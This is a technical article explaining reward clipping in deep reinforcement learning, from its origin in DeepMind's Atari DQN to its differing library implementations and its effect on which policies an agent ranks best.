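# Reward clipping in deep reinforcement learning and how it changes the objective

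## What is reward clipping?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Reward clipping replaces each reward with a value in a small fixed range, usually −1 to 1, before the program learns from it. It became widely known through the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that DeepMind researchers trained on Atari video games from 2013. Clipping let them use the same learning settings for games with very different scoring. However, it can also make large and small rewards identical during training, so the program may learn to pursue something other than the highest score.

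### Rewards, returns and action values

Reinforcement learning divides a problem into an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which responds to them. At each time step, the environment is in some state. In a video game, the state consists of the positions of the objects on the screen and anything else that affects what happens next. The agent takes an action, such as pushing the joystick left, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that can be positive, negative or zero. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions.

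A good policy does not simply grab the largest reward on offer at the next step. It aims at a large return, the sum of all the rewards still to come. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 at the next step adds 10 to the return, and the same reward 100 steps later adds about 3.7. A discount factor below 1 keeps the return finite in a task that never ends. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, a review of research on Atari agents, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) also note that agents generally play better when they maximise the discounted return, even though researchers judge them on the undiscounted return.

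Many algorithms find a policy by estimating action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent that knew the action values of the best possible policy could pick the action with the highest value in every state, without planning ahead. These optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state.

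Q-learning turns this relation into a learning rule. After each step the agent compares its old estimate with a target made from the reward r it has just received and its own estimate for the next state s′, and moves the old estimate part of the way:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The temporal-difference error is the target minus the current estimate, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. Suppose the agent's estimate for an action is 3, the action brings a reward of 10, the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 2, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target is then 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8, the error is 11.8 − 3 = 8.8, and the new estimate is 3 + 0.1 × 8.8 = 3.88. If the target stays the same, repeated updates move the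 estimate toward 11.8.

### Atari games and the deep Q-network

Reward clipping took hold in the Arcade Learning Environment. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, built it on an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, so that researchers could test one agent on dozens of games not designed for it. The agent receives the screen, an image 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and chooses among 18 joystick actions. The reward is typically the change in the game score from one frame to the next. An episode runs from the reset of the game to its end, and the usual measure of performance is the score over an episode, which is the sum of these raw rewards. The environment is still in use. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, reports a general sense among researchers that it has become saturated, but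 argues that it remains useful for studying how agents learn.

Atari games have far too many possible screens for a table with one entry per state and action. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network. The network takes the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels in greyscale, and outputs an estimated value for each available action. Training follows the Q-learning rule, except that each update adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared temporal-difference error. The program stores recent steps and learns from random samples of them, because consecutive frames are too similar to make good training data. Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network on each of seven games, using the same architecture and learning settings. In a longer 2015 article in *Nature*, the group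 extended the work to 49 games and added a second, slowly updated copy of the network to compute the targets.

### Sign clipping and hard clipping

Two different operations go by the name of reward clipping. Sign clipping keeps only the sign of the raw reward r:

sign(r) = 1 if r > 0, 0 if r = 0, −1 if r < 0

Hard clipping cuts the reward off at fixed bounds and leaves everything between them alone. With bounds of −1 and 1 the formula is:

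clip(r) = max(−1, min(1, r))

| Raw reward | Sign clipping | Hard clipping at −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | −1 | −0.3 |
| −50 | −1 | −1 |

The columns differ only in the rows with fractions. Atari scores change by whole numbers, so hard clipping at −1 and 1 turns every non-zero change into 1 or −1, as sign clipping does. This match depends on both the whole-number scores and the bounds. Hard clipping at −5 and 5 would preserve the difference between a reward of 1 and a reward of 4, which sign clipping erases.

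The choice between sign clipping and hard clipping matters when rewards are fractional. Sign clipping turns a reward of 0.01 into 1, so a trivial gain counts as much as a large one. Hard clipping keeps small rewards in proportion, but its effect depends on the units. If a designer divides every reward by 1,000, sign clipping gives the same output as before, but hard clipping may no longer change any reward.

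Either version changes the worked update above in the same way. The reward of 10 becomes 1, and the target falls from 11.8 to 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The error becomes −0.2, so the new estimate is 2.98. With the other numbers held fixed, an experience that raised the estimate under the raw reward now lowers it slightly.

The two DQN papers describe reward clipping differently. In 2013 Mnih and colleagues wrote that they "fixed all positive rewards to be 1" and all negative ones to be −1, which is sign clipping, though their next sentence calls it clipping. The 2015 *Nature* article says they "clipped all positive rewards at 1" and all negative ones at −1, which reads more naturally as hard clipping. DeepMind's released code for the *Nature* experiments, *DQN 3.0*, does use hard clipping. It takes the smaller of the reward and 1, then the larger of the result and −1. Machado and colleagues, however,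 describe the 2015 agent as using only the sign of the reward. Both descriptions are correct for Atari, which is probably why the discrepancy has attracted little notice.

Current software still uses "reward clipping" in both senses. Stable-Baselines3, an open-source library of learning algorithms, replaces each reward with its sign (*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers*). PyTorch's *RewardClipping* instead limits the reward to a range between a minimum and a maximum that the user supplies. A developer who moves a task with fractional rewards from one library to the other, with reward clipping on in both, therefore changes the agent's objective.

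The effect of clipping also depends on the order of operations, which the formulas leave out. Atari agents usually repeat each chosen action for several frames. Stable-Baselines3 uses four by default, and its code adds up the rewards from those frames before clipping the total. Rewards of 10 in two of the four frames therefore become a single reward of 1, whereas clipping each frame separately would give a total of 2. A gain of 10 and a loss of 10 cancel to 0. The agent's total clipped reward is therefore the number of decisions that end with a net gain minus the number that end with a net loss, which can differ from the number of scoring events in the game.

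### Clipped in training, scored on the raw game

Clipping applies only to the rewards the agent learns from. Mnih and colleagues evaluated their agents on the unmodified games in both 2013 and 2015, so the average of 1,705 they report for DQN on the underwater shooting game Seaquest is in the game's own points.

The *DQN 3.0* code clips each reward as soon as it arrives, before storing the step in memory, so the memory from which the network learns has no record of the reward's original size. Every 250,000 steps, the program pauses learning, plays for 125,000 steps with the current network, and calculates the average raw reward per finished episode. If that average is the highest so far, it saves a copy of the network. Raw scores therefore play no part in adjusting the weights, but they do influence which version of the network the researchers end up with. This corrects for clipping only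 modestly, because selecting the version that scores best doesn't train any version to favor larger rewards.

A proxy objective is a quantity that an agent maximises in place of the one its designers care about. An Atari agent's clipped return is a proxy for the score because it ignores the size of rewards and also discounts them. Castro points out that an agent trained with clipping treats rewards of 1 and 1,000 the same, and that most agents do not optimise the undiscounted total that researchers report.

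The difference between the clipped return and the score depends on the game. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) contrasts Pong with Ms. Pac-Man. Clipping changes nothing in Pong, a table-tennis game, because every reward already lies between −1 and 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating one ghost can bring 1,600 points, which DQN reduces to 1. When every non-zero reward is greater than one, the clipped agent maximises how often it receives positive rewards rather than their sum, according to *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

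### Other operations called clipping

Several other operations in deep reinforcement learning have names similar to reward clipping, and an agent may use more than one of them at once. They act at different points in the computation. The example update above, with an estimate of 3 and a target of 11.8, shows how they differ.

Reward clipping is most likely to be confused with clipping the temporal-difference error, because DQN did both and used the range −1 to 1 for each. Error clipping leaves the reward of 10 and the target of 11.8 unchanged but cuts the error of 8.8 to 1, so the estimate moves from 3 to 3.1 instead of 3.88. The estimate still approaches 11.8, but more slowly. If the target stays fixed, the estimate reaches 10.8 after 78 such updates, and the error is then no longer large enough to clip. Reward clipping lowers the target itself to 2.8.

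Clipping the error is equivalent to training with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones. For an error δ, the Huber loss is δ²/2 when δ lies between −1 and 1, and |δ| − 1/2 outside that range. Its slope, δ in the first case and 1 or −1 in the second, equals the clipped error. The *Nature* article refers to clipping the squared error, which made it easy to clip the loss itself by mistake. In *loss clipping in tensor flow on deepmind s dqn*, a question on a programming forum, a developer reports clipping the loss to the range from −1 to 1, after which the agent failed to learn a proper policy. This is probably because the clipped loss has zero slope for large errors. For example, a squared error of 8.8² = 77.4 is cut to 1 and stays at 1 when the network's estimate changes a little, so the network learns nothing from it.

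Error clipping can also shift the value an estimate settles on when the outcome of an action is random. For example, if an action's target is 100 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, its true average is 10. With errors clipped to between -1 and 1, however, the estimate settles near 0.11, where the rare upward errors, each clipped to 1, balance the frequent small downward ones. An agent can therefore undervalue rare large rewards even if its rewards aren't clipped, so researchers who remove one kind of clipping in an experiment should state what they did with the other.

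Gradient clipping acts later still, on the list of numbers that determines how much each weight in the network changes in an update. A common form scales down the whole list when its length exceeds a threshold. A gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, so a threshold of 1 reduces it to (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way. The technique is a general remedy for unstable training and is not specific to rewards. *A Deep Learning Approach for Joint Video Frame and Reward Prediction* (2016), for example, describes a model that predicts the coming frames and rewards of Atari games. Its reward-prediction error oscillated during training on Seaquest until the researchers added gradient clipping. Thresholds of 5 and 1 both worked, and a threshold of 1 eliminated the oscillation completely.

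A designer can also clip the value target, which is the sum of the reward and the discounted value estimate for the next state. This makes sense when the designer knows a limit on the return. If no return in the task can exceed 11, a target of 11.8 must be an overestimate, and cutting it to 11 removes part of the error without changing what the agent should learn. A limit set too low is harmful because it makes all actions worth more than the limit look equally good. Clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1 does not confine values to that range. With γ = 0.99, an agent that received a clipped reward of 1 at every step forever would have a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If its targets were also clipped at 1, a single reward of 1 would look as good as a long run of them.

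Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017, uses another kind of clipping. PPO adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. For each action the agent has tried, it divides the action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. It then multiplies this ratio by the action's advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the policy's average. The training objective gives no further gain for moving the ratio outside a narrow band, often 0.8 to 1.2. If a successful action had a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 gains nothing more in that round of updates. This limits how fast the policy changes, but a raw reward of 1,600 still enters the advantage at full size unless something else reduces it. Atari experiments often clip the rewards as well. The Atari preprocessing code in Stable-Baselines3 does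 so by default before rewards reach the learning algorithm, so a PPO agent trained with it has both clipped ratios and clipped rewards.

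## Why did deep Q-networks clip rewards, and how did this become a default?

Mnih and colleagues used one learning rate for all seven of their 2013 games, although a point in Pong changes the score by 1 and a single event in another game can change it by hundreds or thousands. They wrote that clipping rewards "limits the scale of the error derivatives", which are used to compute each update, and so makes it easier to use one learning rate for several games. They added that clipping could affect how well the agent plays, because it "cannot differentiate between rewards of different magnitude".

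### Why one learning rate did not suit every game

A larger reward raises the target, which produces a larger temporal-difference error, and the network's weights change in proportion to that error. If the network predicts 0, a target of 1,000 gives an error of 1,000 and moves every weight 1,000 times as far as a target of 1 would.

If an agent stores its action values in a table and they all start at zero, multiplying every reward by 1,000 doesn't change how it ranks its actions. The correct values are also multiplied by 1,000, and with a learning rate of 0.1 each estimate still moves a tenth of the way to its target. A neural network behaves differently because each layer's output is multiplied by the next layer's weights, so a change in one layer alters the effect of a change in the next.

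A network with two weights can show the problem. Let v be the lower-layer weight and w the top-layer weight, and let the prediction be w × v. Each update adds (learning rate × error × v) to w and (learning rate × error × w) to v. Suppose both weights start at 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. If the target is 2, the error is 1, both weights rise to 1.1, and the prediction rises from 1 to 1.21. The prediction reaches 1.58 after three updates and eventually settles at 2.

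If the target is 1,000, the first error is 999. Both weights jump to 100.9 and the prediction overshoots to about 10,181. The weights are so large that the next correction sends the prediction to about 8.6 billion. A learning rate of 0.0001 prevents this, and the prediction passes 500 in fewer than 40 updates. But with that learning rate and a target of 2, the prediction needs about 2,700 updates to get from 1 to 1.5, so neither rate works for both targets.

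van Hasselt and colleagues give a more general version of this argument. Updates to the top layer grow in proportion to the error. That is appropriate, because the top layer needs larger weights to produce larger outputs. Updates to the lower layers are proportional to the error multiplied by the top layer's weights. Once the top layer has adapted to the game, both of these are proportional to the size of the targets, so the lower layers' updates grow with its square. Doubling the targets doubles the updates in the top layer but quadruples them in the lower layers. Targets 1,000 times larger make the lower layers' updates a million times larger, although the top layer has already accounted for the difference in scale.

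DQN's optimiser, RMSProp, divides the gradient for each weight by a running average of that gradient's recent size. If all gradients become 1,000 times larger, the division cancels the change. This makes the learning rate less sensitive to the scale of the rewards, but RMSProp works poorly when large rewards are rare.

A single large reward can cause an oversized update and then slow learning from everything else, even when the optimiser rescales gradients. The version of RMSProp in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. At each update, the new average is 0.99 times the old one plus 0.01 times the square of the latest gradient. Suppose a weight's gradient is usually about 1 and a rare reward makes it 1,000. The average jumps from 1 to about 10,000, so the optimiser divides by about 100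 and the update is ten times its normal size. The optimiser then divides ordinary gradients by almost 100 too, and the average takes about 900 updates to fall back to near 1.

van Hasselt and colleagues found a similar problem in an experiment without any game. They trained a small network to convert binary numbers into their values. Almost all the examples lay between 0 and 1,023, but every thousandth example was 65,535. With ordinary gradient descent, the best learning rate was about 0.0003. This was low enough to avoid harmful jumps at the rare examples, but the network hardly improved between them. RMSProp gave very similar results. When the researchers normalised the targets, the best learning rate was ten times higher.

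### How far clipping solved the problem

With clipped rewards and γ = 0.99, no action value can exceed 100 in magnitude, which is the return from a reward of 1 at every step. This limit is the same for every game, and a designer knows it before training starts. With raw rewards of up to 1,600, as in Ms. Pac-Man, the limit is 160,000.

Even with clipped rewards, values can differ a hundredfold or more between games, because clipping does not change how often rewards occur. If an agent receives a clipped reward of 1 once every k decisions, the average value of the states it passes through is 100/k. This average is 10 for an agent that scores at every tenth decision and 0.1 for one that scores at every thousandth.

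van Hasselt and colleagues measured how much variation remained. They trained Double DQN, a variant of DQN that is less prone to overestimating values, on 57 Atari games. One version used the usual clipping and another used raw rewards. A third used raw rewards with Pop-Art, which rescales the targets by running statistics. For each game they recorded the length of the gradient during training and took the median.

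With raw rewards, 95% of these medians fell within a range spanning more than six orders of magnitude. With clipping, the range spanned almost four, and with Pop-Art less than two, from roughly 1 to 20. They concluded that no single learning rate could work on raw rewards without Pop-Art, because the updates would be far too small in some games or far too large in others.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of reward clipping, because when the researchers removed it, they also removed the standard agent's clipping of temporal-difference errors to between −1 and 1. Error clipping limits the gradient directly, whatever the size of the rewards, so it may account for much of the narrowing from six orders of magnitude to four. It cannot explain the still narrower range with Pop-Art, which was run without either kind of clipping.

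A smaller experiment in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* varied only the scale of the rewards. The agent started in the middle of a chain of nine states. It lost 1 point for each move left, and for each move right it received a reward that grew with the distance from the left end. Reaching the right end added 9 points. The agent was an actor-critic, which learns a policy and a value estimate used to judge the policy's actions. It stored both in tables instead of a neural network and used a discount factor of 0.8.

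The researchers multiplied all rewards by a constant, trained 20 copies of the agent for 5,000 steps, and converted the results back to the original units. Multiplying by a positive constant does not change which policy is best, but performance fell rapidly when the constant was much smaller or much larger than 1. The same agent with Pop-Art did better across several orders of magnitude of the constant.

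The tabular agent probably fails here because it is an actor-critic, which turns the size of its errors into action probabilities. Reward scale doesn't matter in the same way for a table of action values. Suppose an actor-critic has two equally likely actions and a learning rate of 0.1. If an action turns out 1 point better than expected, a standard update raises its probability from 50% to 52.5%. If all rewards are multiplied by 100, the same experience raises it to 99.995%, and the agent almost stops trying the other action. If rewards are divided by 100, the probability rises only to 50.025%, and 5,000 steps may be too few to learn much.

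According to the paper, adjusting the learning rate for each reward scale would also have worked in a problem this small, but isn't enough in larger ones. The paper does not test clipping on the chain. Hard clipping would help only with rewards that are too large, because it leaves small ones unchanged.

Dividing all of a game's rewards by a constant would also have limited their size, without changing which policy is best. But the designer would need to know in advance how large each game's rewards were, and a constant that reduces 1,600 to 1 also reduces a reward of 10 to about 0.006. The designer can clip rewards without this information, but van Hasselt and colleagues object that clipping still builds in knowledge about the games, because it assumes that collecting rewards often is about as useful as collecting a high total. They call this a good heuristic for Atari that does not generalise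 to other domains.

### How clipping spread from DQN to other agents

By 2016 researchers had published several improved versions of DQN. Van Hasselt and colleagues say that all of them clipped rewards, and that none of the papers addressed the clipping or explicitly discussed how it affected the agents' behaviour. They say the same of A3C, the actor-critic agent in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which learns from several copies of a game in parallel.

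"Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning", which introduced A3C, largely followed the Double DQN procedure so that the results could be compared. It tuned the learning rate and the amount of gradient clipping on six games, then used the same settings for all 57. It also tested 50 learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.01 on each of five games, and a wide range of them produced good scores in every game. One learning rate could therefore work for several games under the usual Atari procedure, although this experiment cannot show how much of that was due to reward clipping.

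Rainbow, a DeepMind agent from 2017, combined six improvements to DQN. Its designers kept reward clipping to compare it fairly with earlier agents, though they thought that exposing agents to the unmodified game was a promising direction. Clipping was hard to drop because a team that stopped using it would have made its results harder to compare with everyone else's.

Rainbow's design also relied on rewards being small. For each action, it predicts the probabilities of 51 possible returns, spaced evenly from −10 to 10, rather than a single number. Without clipping, the reward for eating one ghost in Ms. Pac-Man would fall far outside that range. Even clipped returns often exceeded 10 in trained agents. Removing clipping from Rainbow would therefore have required changing the range of returns as well.

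Early research on learning from human preferences also used clipping. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short videos of an agent and asked which was better. They used these choices to train a network to predict rewards, and the agent learned from the predicted rewards. For Atari games they used the standard preprocessing, which clipped rewards to between −1 and 1.

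In one test, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" trained its reward predictor on the environment's own rewards instead of on human choices. It clipped the Atari rewards first, so the predictor effectively had to learn only whether a reward was positive, negative or zero. It did not clip the rewards for simulated robots, because their relative sizes matter for learning in those tasks.

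Shared code probably did as much as any paper to spread reward clipping. OpenAI Baselines, a collection of reference implementations, has a component called ClipRewardEnv that sits between the game and the agent and replaces each reward with its sign. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) lists reward clipping among nine Atari-specific details of the Baselines version of PPO and traces it to DQN's 2015 *Nature* article. DI-engine, another open-source library, has a note at the top of its wrapper code (*Source code for ding.envs.env_wrappers.env_wrappers*) saying that its developers borrowed "a lot" from the Baselines file that contains ClipRewardEnv.

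Copying code can keep a practice in use after people have forgotten the reason for it. The file that implements reward clipping also has a component that presses the fire button at the start of games that wait for it. "The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization", an ICLR Blog Track article, reports no source for this component in the literature and says, anecdotally, that nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI knew where it came from. The article also reproduces PPO's clipping of the value loss to match the original results, although one earlier study had found no evidence that this clipping helps and another had suggested that it hurts. Reward clipping has a documented reason, but someone who copies the whole file gets it without having to consider whether that reason applies.

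*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) made clipping an explicit choice by reporting results for two versions of the benchmark, the 57 Atari games with clipped rewards and the same games with raw rewards. PPO with clipped rewards was still used as a baseline on Atari in 2023, when *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* tested other ways to make PPO less sensitive to reward size.

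### Which libraries clip Atari rewards by default today?

Castro compares the default Atari settings of several widely used libraries and lists reward clipping as enabled in all of them. The libraries' documentation supports this for Stable-Baselines3 but casts doubt on it for Gymnasium, which succeeded OpenAI Gym as a common interface to learning environments.

| Library | Clipping in the standard Atari preprocessing |
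|---|---|
| Stable-Baselines3 | On by default, using the sign of the reward |
| CleanRL | On by default, using the code from Stable-Baselines3 |
| Dopamine | On by default, to between −1 and 1, according to Castro |
| Gymnasium | Listed by Castro as on, but the library provides clipping as a separate component |

According to Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers*, a user who wants raw rewards has to turn off the setting `clip_reward`.

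Gymnasium's Atari preprocessing follows the guidelines of Machado and colleagues and leaves rewards unclipped, so Castro's entry appears to be wrong about that code. A Gymnasium user who wants clipped rewards has to add ClipReward, a separate component that keeps rewards between a lower and an upper bound.

Two developers can therefore train the same algorithm on the same game with different objectives if one uses the standard Atari preprocessing in Stable-Baselines3 and the other uses the standard preprocessing in Gymnasium. If their agents score differently, the cause may be the different rewards rather than the algorithm.

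## When does clipping change which policy is best?

Two agents that learn from different rewards can still have the same best policy if both sets of rewards rank policies in the same order. Policies are ranked by expected return, which is the return averaged over all the chance events in the environment. Some transformations of the rewards never change this ranking. Clipping preserves it only in special cases, and in other cases it can rank a very poor policy first.

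### Transformations that keep the ranking

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. It scales every expected return by that number, so a policy with an expected return of 12 still beats one with an expected return of 8 when every reward triples.

Designers can also add certain rewards without changing which policy is best. When the real rewards are rare, a designer may add extra ones to guide the agent, which is called reward shaping. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this leaves the best policy unchanged.

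The reason is that the extra rewards cancel. Over two steps, from s₀ to s₁ to s₂, they add up to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of the middle state cancels, as does every intermediate potential over a whole episode. The final state has a potential of zero by definition, so the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀). In a task that never ends, the discounted potential of the latest state shrinks toward zero, so the total approaches the same value. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

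Other bonuses lack this protection. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the paper, describes an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal but rode in circles instead. It received a bonus for getting closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away, so it collected the bonus again on each lap.

Clipping can create the same fault in a previously sound shaped reward. Suppose the potential rises by 1 on each of three steps toward a goal, and a slide takes the agent back to the start in a single step. Without discounting, a lap earns 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 0. If the program clips rewards after adding the shaping terms, the −3 becomes −1 and each lap earns 2, so the agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating the lap and never reaching the goal.

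Ng and colleagues also proved that any transformation other than positive scaling and potential-based shaping may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later proved that in a given environment with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions rank all policies alike if and only if a designer can turn one into the other by positive scaling, potential-based shaping and redistribution across chance outcomes. Redistribution means changing the rewards for an action's possible results while keeping their average. For example, if an action gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, the designer can give 5 in both cases.

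Applied to clipping, the theorem gives a precise test. Clipping preserves the ranking if and only if there are a positive constant c and a potential Φ such that, for every action in every state,

average clipped reward = c × average raw reward + γ × average Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the averages are over the possible results of that action. Clipping treats each reward separately and takes no account of potentials or probabilities, so there is no general reason for this equation to hold.

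How much clipping changes the reward values is a poor guide to whether it changes the ranking of policies. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying all rewards by a huge constant changes their values a lot but leaves the ranking the same. Two sets of tiny rewards with opposite signs are almost equal numerically, yet they rank policies in opposite orders.

Scaling rewards can disrupt learning, as it did on the nine-state chain, and can also change how an agent behaves if it deliberately randomises its actions. A Boltzmann-rational policy chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's value, so scaling rewards up makes it favour the better action more strongly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists shaping and redistribution, but not scaling, as changes that leave Boltzmann-rational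 policies the same.

### Adding a constant is safe only in some tasks

The effect of adding the same number to every reward depends on how long episodes last. With γ = 0.99, an extra 1 per step adds 63.4 to every policy's return in a task that always lasts 100 steps, and 100 in a task that never ends. In both cases, the ranking of policies stays the same.

If the agent's actions affect when the episode ends, the extra reward favours policies that take longer to finish. A policy that finishes in 10 steps gains 9.6, and one that takes 100 steps gains 63.4. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a grid in which the agent receives −1 on every step until it reaches a goal. The best policy takes the shortest route. If the designer adds 1 to every reward, all rewards become 0 and all policies are equally good. Adding 2 would be worse, because the agent would earn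 1 for every step it stayed away from the goal.

Potential-based shaping explains the difference. Skalse and Abate note that adding a constant is a special case of shaping, in which every state has the same potential. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of −100 everywhere, each step earns an extra 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1. But *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines shaping so that the potential is zero in a terminal state, where an episode ends. The last step of an episode must therefore earn an extra 0 + 100 = 100, which compensates the agent for the 1s it would have earned if the episode had continued forever. A designer who adds only 1 on the last step leaves out the other 99.

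Adding a constant to every reward can change which reward differences clipping removes, even if the shift alone doesn't change which policy is best. Naik and colleagues tested Q-learning on a never-ending task of managing a queue of jobs for a set of servers. The agent receives a reward of 1, 2, 4 or 8 for accepting a job, depending on its priority, and 0 for rejecting it. They added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to all rewards. None of these shifts changes the ranking of policies, but the performance of ordinary Q-learning varied greatly between them. They did not clip the rewards, but the table shows what either kind of clipping would do.

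| Added to every reward | Reject | Accept, pays 1 | Accept, pays 2 | Accept, pays 4 | Accept, pays 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The five versions of the task have the same best policy before clipping, but clipping turns them into four different problems. With no shift, the clipped agent has no reason to keep a server free for a job that pays 8, because a job that pays 1 earns the same clipped reward and is available now. With a shift of 4 or 8, accepting and rejecting are equally good. With a shift of −8, only the most valuable jobs make a difference.

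### When clipping is harmless

Hard clipping leaves every return unchanged if all the raw rewards already lie within the clipping bounds, as they do in Pong with bounds of −1 and 1. Sign clipping can change rewards even within those bounds, because it replaces every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1.

Both kinds of clipping also preserve the ranking of policies if all non-zero rewards have the same magnitude m. Sign clipping turns rewards of −m, 0 and m into −1, 0 and 1. This divides every reward by the same positive number, which doesn't change the ranking. Hard clipping does the same if m is at least 1, and leaves the rewards unchanged if m is less than 1.

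The condition applies to the rewards that reach the clipping step, which may differ from those in the game's rules. If the program adds up rewards from several frames before clipping, two hits worth 10 points each can become a single reward of 20, and the rewards no longer all have the same magnitude.

Clipping can also be harmless by luck. Suppose every episode opens with an unavoidable bonus of 100, and all later rewards are 0 or 1. Clipping cuts the bonus to 1, which lowers every policy's return by 99. This is the same as shaping with a potential of 99 in the opening state and 0 everywhere else. If every policy collects a large reward at the same time, clipping that reward doesn't change which policy is best.

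Clipping can change how some policies rank without changing which policy is best. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that earns separate rewards for cleaning an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true rewards are 1, 1.5 and 3. Clipping at 1 would make each room worth 1, so cleaning the attic and bedroom would rank above cleaning the kitchen, by 2 to 1. The true rewards favour the kitchen, by 3 to 2.5. But a robot with time for all three rooms would clean all three under either set of rewards. This misranking matters only if the robot has to choose, for instance because it has time for either the kitchen or the other two rooms.

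Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, not just which one is best, because learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy. An agent that fails to find the best policy under clipped rewards will settle on another whose total clipped reward is high, but whose score may be low.

### Counting rewards instead of adding them up

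When rewards differ in size, clipping separates two things that the raw return combines. Take a task in which all non-zero rewards are at least 1. The raw return of a policy is then

raw return = N × m

where N is the discounted number of rewards the policy collects, with a reward t steps away counting as γᵗ, and m is the average size of those rewards, weighted in the same way. Clipping replaces every size with 1, so the clipped return is just N. The agent learns to collect rewards as often and as early as possible, and their average size plays no part.

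If all the policies worth considering collect rewards of about the same average size, the one that collects the most rewards (the highest N) also has the highest total (N × m). In many games a skilled player scores more often than a weaker one but gets the same mix of small and large rewards, so clipping would do little harm. Clipping reverses the order of two policies when one collects more rewards but the other has the higher total. For example, if policy A collects three times as many rewards as policy B, clipping favours A, but the raw rewards favour B if its rewards are on average more than three times as large.

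The same applies to negative rewards. Without discounting, a policy that receives three rewards of 1 and two of −50 has a clipped return of 3 − 2 = 1 but a raw return of −97.

### A reversal with no limit on the loss

Suppose an agent has to choose between two paths. The first pays 1 on each of steps 0 to 4, where step 0 is the present and its reward is not discounted. The second pays nothing on steps 0 to 3 and 100 on step 4. With γ = 0.99, the first path is worth

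1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ = 4.90

with or without clipping, because none of its rewards exceeds 1. The second path has a raw value of 100 × 0.99⁴ = 96.1. Clipping cuts the 100 to 1 and the value to 0.96. The raw rewards favour the second path by a factor of almost 20, and the clipped rewards favour the first by a factor of about 5.

This can happen even when the large reward is far below 100. The second path has the higher raw value as soon as its reward exceeds 4.90/0.961, or about 5.1. If the reward is 5, the first path is better with or without clipping, so clipping does no harm. With a reward of 6, clipping makes the agent choose the wrong path, though it loses less than 1 point of return.

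From there, the lost return grows without limit. If the reward on step 4 is x, an agent that follows the clipped rewards gives up 0.961x − 4.90. That is 91 when x is 100, about 956 when x is 1,000, and about 960,000 when x is a million. The agent's choice stays the same because clipping sets every x of 1 or more to 1. Its share of the available return falls from 5.1% at x = 100 to 0.5% at x = 1,000 and approaches zero as x grows.

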